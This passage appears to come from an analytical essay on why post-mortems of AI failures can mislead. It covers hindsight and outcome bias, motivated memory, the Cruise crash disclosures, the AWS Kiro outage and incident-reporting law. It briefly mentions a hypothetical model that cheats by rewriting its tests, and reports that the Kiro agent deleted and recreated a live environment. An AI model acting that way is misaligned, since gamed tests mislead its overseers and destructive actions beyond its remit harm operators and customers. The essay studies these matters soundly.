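*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely. For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Knowing the outcome then accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in people's answers.

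The effect also varied widely around the average, depending on how familiar people were with the task and what they learned about the outcome. Almanac questions about general facts could produce unusually large effects. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that hindsight bias might change nobody's decisions in some conditions and those of up to 27% of people in others. They also found an asymmetry in the effect, which suggested to them that it comes mainly from how people process information, a separate source of error from self-interest.

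More recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have given mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated two classic designs. The first was Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore an ending they have read. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among the 890 people Chen's team tested. The second design, from a 1977 paper by Slovic and Fischhoff, concerns what people expect to happen next once they have learned a result. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports an effect of 0.40 among 608 people for this design.

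The atlas also lists two failures to replicate the 1975 work, Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025). The second paper, also called *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. The two studies are probably not independent. Both looked for a link with symptoms of depression, and the papers report the main result in almost the same words, which suggests a single project written up twice.

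The Brazilian result is also less negative than the label "failed" implies. Seda and colleagues pooled all their comparisons and found a small effect of 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37. The exact figure deserves little weight because it lies oddly close to the bottom of that interval, but the whole interval is above zero, as hindsight bias predicts. The interval is also well below the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two results.

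Several other things might explain the different results. Seda's team had less than half as many participants as Chen's, and if the team divided them among several endings, as Fischhoff had, each comparison could easily miss a modest effect. Their participants also came from a different country and may have found a passage about the British in Nepal harder to engage with. The original experiment also had a weakness, because Fischhoff took his comparison group from the first experiment and did not randomly assign people to know the ending or not.

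The wording of the question may also matter. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which people gave the actual outcome a 59% chance when asked to judge in hindsight. When the same people were then asked to judge as if in foresight, they lowered it to 49%, almost exactly the overall level for foresight questions. These participants could set the outcome aside when they understood that they should, whereas Fischhoff's students mostly could not. If success depends so much on how people understand the task, two teams with slightly different instructions could get quite different results.

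In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff is more confident. He reports that later studies have found the bias in many kinds of experiment and in real life, that other disciplines have linked it to practical problems in clinical diagnosis, court judgments and safety engineering, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. He is reviewing a field he founded, but the breadth of the evidence counts in his favour. The failure of a single vignette in one country does little to undermine results from many different tasks, but it does make it unwise to subtract any one figure, such as 10.8 points, from a practitioner's estimate.

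Even a modest shift in remembered probability can matter when an event seemed unlikely beforehand. If an engineer would have put the chance of cheating at 5% but later remembers it as 15%, the risk she thinks she accepted has tripled. Reviewers might reasonably forgive a team for not investigating a 5% risk but criticise it for ignoring a 15% one.

### Judging a decision by its result

Hindsight bias alone could make a past decision look worse, because a risk that seems larger in retrospect seems more foolish to have taken. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether a bad result also directly affects how people judge the decision. They told people the exact risks so that knowing the result could not change anyone's estimate of them.

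In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes pain and has forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Twenty students, reminded in the instructions to judge the thinking behind the decision, rated it from +3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

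Across seven such pairs of cases, decisions with good results scored 0.70 points higher. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the comparisons and the failed version higher in 9%. They rated both the same in the remaining 46%, often because they remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Since each student saw both versions, the experiment probably understated the bias.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the choice, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. Both effects are much larger than the average for hindsight bias, though they come from a single story.

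Most of these participants thought they should take the result into account, averaging more than 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". But 44 people chose one of the two lowest answers, and those among them who read that the operation had failed still rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations lower. The group is small, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that a reviewer can sincerely promise to judge only the decision and fail to do so.

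### Hospital incidents with different endings

In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) used a setting much closer to an incident review than a heart patient's choice. They wrote three hospital incidents based on real ones, involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose, and followed each with the findings of an investigation, including the contributing factors. Each incident had three versions with the same events and findings but different outcomes, in which the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm, or died. Each participant read all three incidents, one with each outcome, in random order.

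The researchers recruited 212 participants through Twitter/X, of whom 100 were members of the public, 71 were healthcare staff and 41 were experts in patient safety or investigation. Experts with a clinical background needed safety training, a relevant job and at least ten completed investigations. For each incident, participants rated on a five-point scale how responsible the staff were for causing it, how avoidable it was and how important it was to investigate. They also chose up to five of eight recommendations, of which two were punitive and six ranged from weak to strong in their likely effect on safety.

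The table gives the results that Lea and colleagues report.

| | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of staff (1 to 5) | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Avoidability (1 to 5) | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating (1 to 5) | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| Punitive recommendations chosen | 42 | 45 | 67 |
| Members of the public choosing at least one | 25.0% | 27.0% | 34.0% |
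| Healthcare staff choosing at least one | 12.7% | 12.7% | 25.4% |
| Experts choosing at least one | 14.6% | 12.2% | 24.4% |

Participants held staff more responsible when the patient died, although the staff had done the same things and the investigation had found the same factors. The difference of 0.26 points is small but statistically clear. Punitive recommendations rose from 42 to 67, but remained a small minority of the roughly 800 recommendations that participants chose for each ending. An overall score for how much the recommendations focused on individuals barely changed.

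Ratings of avoidability were high and did not change with the outcome. Lea and colleagues suggest that hindsight bias may be the reason, since every participant knew that something had gone wrong. They could not test this because nobody rated the incidents without knowing how they ended.

Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces these biases without eliminating them. Experts blamed staff less overall, and those with a clinical background gave an average responsibility rating of 2.82, against 3.67 from the public. But the share of experts who chose a punitive recommendation rose by about ten percentage points between the mildest outcome and death, much the same as the rise among the public. The number of experts choosing punishment rose from six to ten, which is too few for a firm comparison. The study is therefore better evidence that experts assign less blame overall than that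 a bad outcome affects their judgment less.

The strongest effect in the table is on the wish to investigate. If companies behave like these participants, they will look hardest at the incidents that did the most harm. An AI developer may then hold a thorough review when a cheating model reaches customers but write only a short note when staff catch one in training, although the developer could learn the same lesson from both incidents.

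People who had been victims of a safety incident, or whose close relative had been, rated staff responsibility half a point higher than others did. This difference was about twice the effect of a death. Having been involved in an incident as a member of staff made no significant difference.

In both Aiyer's study and Lea's, people judged the same conduct less kindly when it ended worse. One of Aiyer's results appears to contradict Lea's, because people in the heart case thought the decision maker more responsible when the operation succeeded than when it failed. But Aiyer and colleagues asked about responsibility for the decision to operate, which after a success sounds like credit, while Lea and colleagues asked about responsibility for causing an incident.

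Professionals also show outcome bias when they assess work they know well. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 doctors who supervise trainees to assess six short cases. In one, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version and deteriorates from an undiagnosed clot in the other. Each supervisor saw three cases with good outcomes and three with bad ones, and did not know the purpose of the study. On a ten-point scale, the same work scored an average of 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. The pass mark in the Netherlands, where the study took place, is 6, so the average fell from a pass to a fail.

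In their written comments, the supervisors also made 31% more negative points after bad outcomes. Yet about 97% of their points concerned the trainee's reasoning, and hardly any mentioned what had happened to the patient. The criticisms in a post-mortem can therefore be entirely about process even when many of them were prompted by the outcome. van Sassen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians found twice as many errors in the same diagnostic process when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

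The trainee made a real mistake in both versions of the pneumonia case, so the lower mark may have been the fairer one. People can overlook bad decisions that turn out well, as well as fault good ones that turn out badly. If tests had sped up on ten earlier runs and nobody had opened the output, all ten would have ended harmlessly and the team would have no retrospective accounts of them.

### Good reasons to change one's mind

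Learning how something ended is often a good reason to revise a belief, and no bias at all. Fischhoff and Beyth concede this with an example. An urn contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and somebody draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The first four draws give two of each colour, and the fifth is blue. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the right probability of blue on the next draw is

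(blue balls drawn + 1) / (all balls drawn + 2),

which is 3/6, or 50%, after four draws and 4/7, or about 57%, after five. Somebody who raises the estimate after seeing the fifth ball has reasoned correctly. The mistake would be to claim that it had been 57% all along.

An engineer whose model has cheated should likewise think cheating more likely in future runs, and perhaps conclude that it was more likely in this one than she had realised. Her account goes wrong only if she also changes her memory of what she expected. This distinction weakens the evidence from Fischhoff's first experiment, because participants could reasonably have learned something about colonial wars from the outcome. It matters much less for the Nixon study and his other two experiments, which asked people what they had believed, or would have believed, without knowing the outcome.

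The same process may improve people's judgment and distort their memory of what they expected. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes work by Groß and colleagues (2023), who found that people misremembered their earlier estimates after learning the true values of other, similar objects. Their estimates for new objects also improved. On this evidence, a practitioner who has learned a great deal from an incident might give better advice about the next training run while remembering her own earlier expectations less accurately.

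Bad outcomes can also be fair evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who does not know what the decision maker knew may reasonably suspect that a disaster followed from poor thinking. An outsider who reads about an AI incident is usually in this position. The engineer knew what was on her screen, so the result should not change her view of whether she reasoned well from it. Baron and Hershey add that people can sensibly punish more severely when the consequences are worse, since it is often hard to establish what somebody knew and the amount of harm is some evidence of negligence. The objection therefore applies in part to Lea's question about responsibility, but it is weaker there because the participants had the investigation's findings. It applies little to Baron and Hershey's own experiment, which supplied all the relevant facts.

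### From vignettes to engineers

Most of these results concern short written stories about strangers, and the effects are often small. Lea and colleagues reply that a small bias can enter an investigation at several points: when managers decide whether to investigate, when reviewers assign responsibility, and when they choose remedies. That argument is sound if the errors point the same way, since random mistakes by several witnesses tend to cancel out. Here the errors probably do point the same way, because the witnesses all know that the model cheated.

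Psychologists use invented stories because a real incident has only one ending, so nobody can compare judgements of it with judgements of an identical case that ended well. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) gives the example of an Italian court that in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison. The group had failed to warn the public of an earthquake that killed about 300 people six days later. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014. Bernstein and colleagues think the first court expected the group to have known more than the group could have. That is plausible, but the case cannot prove it, because there would have been no trial without the earthquake.

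None of these experiments tested machine-learning engineers. The participants were mainly students, online workers, healthcare staff and members of the public, and the effects could be stronger or weaker in AI development. They could be stronger for failures that surprise their developers, because hindsight bias multiplied the odds most for surprising outcomes in Fischhoff's first experiment. But many AI failures in training hurt nobody, which could weaken the effects, since Lea's results suggest that reviewers become harsher mainly when somebody dies. Engineers describing their own decisions also know far more than a vignette contains, which might anchor their memories or give them more material for a convincing story. They often write post-mortems as a team, while Lea and colleagues studied individuals and do not know whether a group would reduce the bias or add to it.

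An AI company could measure both biases in its own staff. To test for hindsight bias, it could ask engineers during each training run how likely they think it is that the model is cheating, record their answers, and ask them to recall those answers some months later. To test for outcome bias, it could give reviewers the record of one run up to 12 March. It would tell half of them that the faster tests came from new hardware and the other half that the model was rewriting the tests, then count how many faults each half finds in the engineer's decision to continue.

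## The view that accounts serve those who give them

Hindsight bias can affect even disinterested witnesses, but most practitioners who describe an AI failure have something to lose, because their reputation, their job or their company's sales may depend on what people think caused it. Critics of retrospective accounts argue that these interests distort the accounts twice, first when practitioners remember the events and again when their organisation decides what to publish. The first distortion need not involve lying, because it can come from motivated recall, in which people sincerely remember events in a way that favours themselves or their group.

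### Managers who remember better results

Some of the best evidence from a real workplace comes from Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*. They studied a chain of food and beverage stores whose managers competed every quarter for a bonus. A higher rank among all the managers brought a larger bonus, and the median bonus was about 22% of basic pay for the quarter. Every manager received the full ranking and discussed it with a superior.

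In late 2015 the researchers asked managers to recall their rank in a tournament whose results they had seen about two months earlier. The researchers paid $1.50 for any answer within ten places of the truth, did not let managers confer or check their phones, and promised that the employer would never see the answers. They found that 56% of managers remembered a rank more than ten places too good and 24% one more than ten places too bad. On average, managers remembered their rank as over 30 places better than it was, in a company with fewer than about 300 stores.

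The best-performing managers remembered their ranks quite accurately. Errors became common just below the top, and they were mostly flattering even in the middle of the ranking, where a manager could as easily err in either direction. Still, the correlation between remembered and actual rank was 0.71. Somebody who had only the managers' recollections could tell good quarters from bad ones fairly well, but would overestimate how well most managers had done.

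Managers with flattering memories were also about 20 percentage points more likely to predict a better result for the next tournament than their record justified. Fernbach and Walters (2021) found, in three studies of about 900 investors, that people remembered their past investments as performing better than they had and became overconfident about future ones. A safety team that remembers its monitoring catching more than it did could be similarly overconfident about its next model.

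The result is more troubling for research interviews because the managers were promised confidentiality. They had no employer to impress, yet most still erred in their own favour. Anonymity may remove a practitioner's reason to lie, but it does not correct sincere mistakes of memory. The bias was weakest for a bonus that depended partly on neighbouring stores, so people may remember a group's results more accurately than their own. Still, a rank is a single number that managers had seen in a table, and nobody has run a similar test on engineers' memories of a training run.

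### Forgetting unwelcome feedback

A field study cannot assign good and bad results at random, so some other difference between managers might explain part of the pattern. Zimmermann (2020) had more control in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*. He gave people an intelligence test, put them in groups of ten, and told them whether they had scored higher or lower than three randomly chosen members of their group. Good news had a lasting effect on people's beliefs about their performance, while the effect of bad news faded. A month later, they also recalled bad news less accurately than good.

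Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, repeated the experiment in Lyon. After a month, 89% of people with good news recalled it correctly, compared with 75% of those with bad news, a gap less than half the size of Zimmermann's. In a simplified version with 753 US residents and a delay of about ten days, the figures were 73% and 64%.

Prati and Saucet also tested a rival explanation, that people in a good mood find good news easier to recall. Some of the Lyon participants watched sad film clips before the memory test. They still recalled good news more often than bad (88% to 77%), although a gap of that size could be chance in so small a group. In the US survey, the half of participants in lower moods showed a similar gap (74% to 63%) that is less likely to be chance. Mood therefore does not seem to explain the effect, but Prati and Saucet add that economists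 still disagree about whether people forget bad news because they would prefer to.

Most people in both replications remembered their bad news correctly. The effect is modest, and it would be wrong to dismiss a practitioner's account because of it. But when people in Lyon summarised the first session, those with bad news also left out more of the parts about the intelligence test. An interviewer would find such omissions hard to notice, because a practitioner who forgets an awkward meeting says nothing false about it.

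### Memory and responsibility

In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020) studied how people remember their own conduct. Across five experiments, 3,190 participants each made five decisions about how to divide money with anonymous partners. They later recalled the average share they had given and could earn a bonus for accuracy. In the two laboratory experiments, the wait included only about five minutes of number problems.

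Overall, people remembered being slightly more generous than they had been, by 0.13 to 0.23 standard deviations. In four of the experiments, people also said what division they considered fair. Those who had given less than their own standard accounted for nearly all the bias, and in three of these experiments they overstated their generosity by 0.30 to 0.54 standard deviations. Those who had met their standard showed no bias, even if the standard was low. If everybody were simply guessing from their idea of fairness, people who had given more than they thought fair might have remembered giving less than they did, but this did not happen.

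Many people who fell short of their own standard still remembered correctly. In the third experiment, 64 of the 143 people who fell short made an error, and roughly two thirds of those errors were flattering.

In the last experiment, Carlson and colleagues made new participants enter exactly the choices that earlier participants had made freely, and told them they were not responsible for the result. Among those whose assigned choices fell below their own standards, people who felt no responsibility remembered the amounts without bias, while people who felt responsible anyway overstated them by 0.50 standard deviations. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Motivated Memory in Dictator Games* (Saucet and Villeval, 2019) supports their interpretation. Participants in that experiment remembered their generous choices better than their selfish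 ones, but the difference disappeared when a computer made the choices at random.

If the same applies to engineers, the person who made a decision that turned out badly is the most likely to misremember it. In the invented case, that is the engineer who let the run continue. A colleague looking at the same screen would have less reason to misremember the moment.

Kouchaki and Gino (2016) made a better-known claim in this field, that people's memories of their own unethical acts fade. FORRT's *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time* lists two failed attempts to replicate their work. In one, *No evidence for unethical amnesia for imagined actions*, Stanley, Yang and De Brigard (2018) argue that the original study confused how a memory feels with how accurate it is. The case for motivated recall is stronger without that study, because Huffman and Carlson both compared what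 people remembered with a record of what had happened.

### Taking credit and placing blame

People also tend to attribute good events more to internal, lasting and wide-ranging causes, such as their own ability, and bad events more to outside or temporary ones. Psychologists call this self-serving attribution. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004), in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, combined 266 studies and found a large average difference of 0.96 standard deviations. The difference was much smaller in Asian samples (0.30) than in American ones (1.05), so practitioners in different places may not slant their explanations to the same degree.

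This bias is directly relevant to causal claims, but the figure of 0.96 does not measure how often such claims are wrong. Competent people may really succeed through skill and fail through bad luck. The meta-analysis compares how people explain good and bad events, without checking each explanation against an independent record of the cause.

Self-interest can also work against hindsight bias. Hindsight may lead the engineer to remember suspecting the model, but a wish to protect herself may lead her to remember that nothing looked suspicious. The two errors might partly cancel out, but nobody could tell from her account whether they had, or which was larger.

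### How its readers shape a post-mortem

Before a company publishes a post-mortem, many people who did not see the failure review it, including lawyers looking for sentences that an opponent could use in court. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches. They found that lawyers often directed the investigations and discouraged technical investigators from writing down their findings or recommendations, so that plaintiffs could not obtain them. As a result, the company may have no full written account of the cause, even for its own staff.

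Rules of evidence may also affect which subjects a company discusses freely. US federal courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, but many do not extend that protection to the investigation that led to the repair. A company therefore takes less legal risk when it describes what it has fixed than when it describes its mistakes. US law gives aviation stronger protection by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages, but AI developers' own post-mortems have no equivalent protection.

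Customers want to know whether they can keep using the product. They are most reassured by a cause that lies outside the product and that the company has already fixed, such as a wrong setting or one employee's mistake. A finding that the model tends to take shortcuts would worry them more, since it might apply to everything they use the model for.

Investors may prompt similar explanations. In *Attributions in the Board Room*, Bettman and Weitz (1983) analysed letters to shareholders in corporate annual reports. Companies attributed bad results to outside, uncontrollable causes more than they did good results. Bettman and Weitz could not tell whether managers wanted to look good or sincerely saw events that way. Managers plan for success, so they may well believe that a failure came from outside.

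Regulators can give a company reasons both to hide a failure and to admit it. They may punish the company for a failure it admits, but more severely for one it hides. How a company weighs these risks probably depends on whether it expects the regulator to find out anyway.

These pressures are strongest where an account covers people's decisions. Sidhu and colleagues say that investigators need records of design changes, documented safeguards, assumptions about risk, and who approved or escalated what. Such records can show that a manager accepted a risk that later caused harm. A company can publish every command a model ran and still omit all of these records. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach.

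### Cruise and the October 2023 crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

In its first statements to the press, Cruise described the other driver's collision and said that the taxi had braked hard, but left out the dragging, which the taxi's cameras had recorded. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to examine its conduct, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. At those meetings, staff meant to let the video "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and they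 did not mention the dragging aloud.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the rest from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The department suspended the company's permits for driverless cars on 24 October.

Cruise had also omitted the dragging from a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. In November it admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Quinn Emanuel had blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but had not found that employees intended to deceive regulators. On the question of intent, a law firm's review for its own client deserves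 less weight than the client's later admission to prosecutors.

The omission changed the apparent cause of the woman's injuries. In the shorter version, a human driver caused the accident and the taxi braked as hard as it could. The full version adds that, after the driver caused the first injury and the taxi came to rest, the taxi's software caused further harm. A reader who checked each sentence of the first statement about the taxi's braking might have found no mistake.

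### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In the Cruise case a video settled what had happened. The dispute over an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, is harder to resolve because the two sides agree on many of the events but disagree about the cause.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system in December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing service was down for 13 hours. Amazon replied the same day in *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It said the interruption was brief, affected one cost-tracking tool in one region, and was caused by "user error", namely an employee's misconfigured access permissions. Amazon argued that the same thing could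 have happened with any other developer tool or with a manual change. It also said the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage involving AI was false.

Amazon's argument supports its claim that the permissions contributed to the outage, since Kiro could not have deleted the system if it had lacked permission. But the argument does not show that Kiro made no difference. Although somebody could have caused the outage by hand, the counterfactual test also depends on what an engineer with the same permissions would probably have done. If most engineers would have chosen a smaller repair, Kiro's decision was a contributing factor too.

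Both sides have an interest in how the outage is explained. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so an employee's mistake is a less damaging explanation for it than a flaw in the agent. It also agreed that permissions had been wrong and said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests it considered the permissions a real weakness. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and it reported that some Amazon staff were sceptical of AI tools the company was pressing them to use. Neither side published the logs of Kiro's actions and the engineer's instructions. An outsider can reasonably conclude that Kiro was involved in the outage and that the permissions were too broad, but not that either was *the* cause.

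### What the law requires

Companies can no longer choose whether to report certain incidents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final amended version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident.

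SB 53 requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could provide all four without explaining why the model behaved as it did.

The EU's AI Act requires more. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or in medical devices, must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 in most other cases. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

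The provider therefore makes a causal judgement before it reports anything. A company that sincerely attributes a failure to user error might conclude it has nothing to report, although the Act also covers harm a system causes indirectly. Companies' first judgements about cause may thus affect which incidents regulators hear about.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, came into force in July 2026. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 applies to providers of those systems, so its deadlines will have little practical effect until then.

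Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice have more exact deadlines and are expected to provide a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed.

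| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 |
| Deadline for first report | 2, 10 or 15 days | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Questions about cause | Likely cause at first, definitive causes later | Root cause analysis under the code | None specifically |
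| Near misses | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded; the code asks for related near-miss data | Included if deception of the developer materially raises catastrophic risk |

The European forms look more useful than California's as evidence about causes. A question about root causes requires someone to investigate them, and a two-stage report lets the company correct its first answer. But the form also encourages a company to name a single root cause even when several factors contributed. A regulator who receives both reports can at least see whether the explanation changed, and ask why.

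### When an account becomes evidence

Even a voluntary post-mortem may end up in a legal case. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

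The FTC is using its power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. Suppose a company blames a faulty setting in its published post-mortem, but its engineers blamed the model in their messages. An investigator with both could treat the difference as evidence of deception. This gives the company a reason to publish only what its records support.

Investigation also gives a company a reason to publish less and to keep fewer candid records. Schwarcz and colleagues found this caution in cybersecurity, where lawsuits after a breach are common. If AI developers respond in the same way, investigations could make public accounts more accurate but less informative, and leave engineers with fewer records when they try to find the cause of an incident themselves.

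### Reasons to expect candour

Defenders of these accounts reply that practitioners and companies also have good reasons to tell the truth. A developer deals with the same regulators, customers and researchers for years, and one exposed falsehood may harm it more than the original incident. Cruise, for example, lost its permits after officials concluded that it had withheld information. There is also some evidence that investors reward frankness. Lee, Peterson and Tiedens (2004), in *Mea Culpa*, studied the annual reports of 14 companies over 21 years and found that those that blamed poor results on their own controllable decisions had higher share prices a year later. However, the sample is small, and well-run companies may find it easier to admit mistakes.

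Staff can contradict a false account. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them, more than the securities regulator or the auditors had. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers. But speaking out remains risky and uncommon. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, and California's regulator still learned of it from another agency.

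Penalties are a further deterrent. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to report an incident, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. Cruise's two federal penalties totaled $2 million, and losing its permits surely hurt the company more. Both the fines and the suspension depended on a video that contradicted the company's account. A false claim about why a model learned to cheat is much harder to expose, because there may be no record that refutes it until somebody reruns the training.

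Experiments suggest that people remember more accurately when accuracy matters more to them. *Motivated Memory in Economics*, a review, reports that substantially higher stakes reduced the bias and led people to remember bad news as well as good. But people in these studies earned money for being right. A practitioner who writes a post-mortem may also have a lot at stake, but benefit more from a flattering account than an accurate one.

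Many software companies try to change those stakes with blameless review. The organisation promises not to punish people for honest mistakes, and the written review describes the conditions that led to a decision, not who was to blame. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) provides some evidence for the idea from eight hospital units. Units whose nurses thought better of their managers recorded more medication errors, apparently because the nurses were more willing to report them. Eight units are too few to prove this, but the result suggests that a team with few recorded incidents may just not be reporting them.

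Blameless review has better support as a way to get people to speak than as a way to correct what they remember. It might improve memory too, since people in Carlson's last experiment remembered without bias when they felt no responsibility, but those people had made no real choice. The engineer did let the run continue, and she may still feel responsible after being promised that she won't be punished. Among Carlson's participants, about 30% felt some responsibility even for choices that the experimenters had forced on them.

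### Admissions against interest

Defenders also argue that readers should give extra weight to statements that harm the person who makes them. Similarly, US courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they may accept one from an unavailable witness if it was so damaging that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. By this reasoning, research lead Kai Chen's remark that weak internal controls contributed to OpenAI's incidents is more persuasive than Chen's remark that the models had improved faster than expected, because the second remark could also serve to advertise the models.

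The principle works only if the reader knows the speaker's interests. Amazon's admission of user error reflected badly on its access controls but helped its AI product, so it was only partly against the company's interest. A company may also admit to a small fault it has already fixed in order to draw attention away from a larger one.

A sincere admission can also be mistaken. Among the managers who misremembered their rank by more than ten places, 30% remembered it as worse than it was. The engineer in the invented case wrongly blamed her own team's change, although she had nothing to gain from doing so and could have blamed bad luck or another team.

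## The view that accounts show how the work looked, not a single cause

The engineer's mistake about the hard problems would not trouble David Woods, Sidney Dekker and Richard Cook, who study accidents, or John Allspaw, a software engineer who applies their ideas to online services. They would want her account because it can explain why letting the run continue seemed sensible on 12 March. They think investigators should not ask anyone for a single cause of a failure in a complex system.

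### Many conditions, each of them normal

Hospitals, airlines and power stations are dangerous, so the people who run them have added defences such as backup equipment, training and rules. Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, concludes that a catastrophe in such a system happens only when several small faults combine, each of them necessary. Such faults are always present, and staff treat them as minor because they usually are. AI companies have had less time to build defences, so a single fault may do more damage there.

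Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, compares two official inquiries into the same plane crash, one by the airline and one by the aviation authority that employed the air traffic controller. The authority cleared the controller and blamed the pilots' use of automation and their hurry to land. The airline blamed the controller's poor language skills and inattention, a faulty navigation database and a lack of radar coverage. Dekker thinks all these factors mattered, since without any one of them the flight would probably have ended differently, but that each inquiry was wrong to present its own selection as the causes. He also thinks the selection probably depends on whom the investigator works for, which fits the evidence on company interest.

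Dekker sees a "root cause" as just the place where somebody stopped looking. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, likewise holds that finding causes after an accident depends on "a pragmatic stop-rule". In his O'Reilly essay *The infinite hows*, Allspaw quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson on why investigators stop where they do. They may have reached a familiar kind of event, a broken rule, or something they can fix. They may also run out of information, or find that the next cause back may embarrass the organisation. Many inquiries stop at an operator because it is hard to trace causes back through a person. An AI company might stop at "the model misbehaved" for the same reason.

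The Canadian judge Virgil Moshansky investigated the 1989 crash of an Air Ontario flight at Dryden. The pilot had taken off with ice and snow on the wings, which many inquiries would have called the probable cause. Moshansky looked beyond the pilot's decision. His commission named no probable cause and made 191 recommendations, including some on management turnover and airline mergers.

### Why the action made sense

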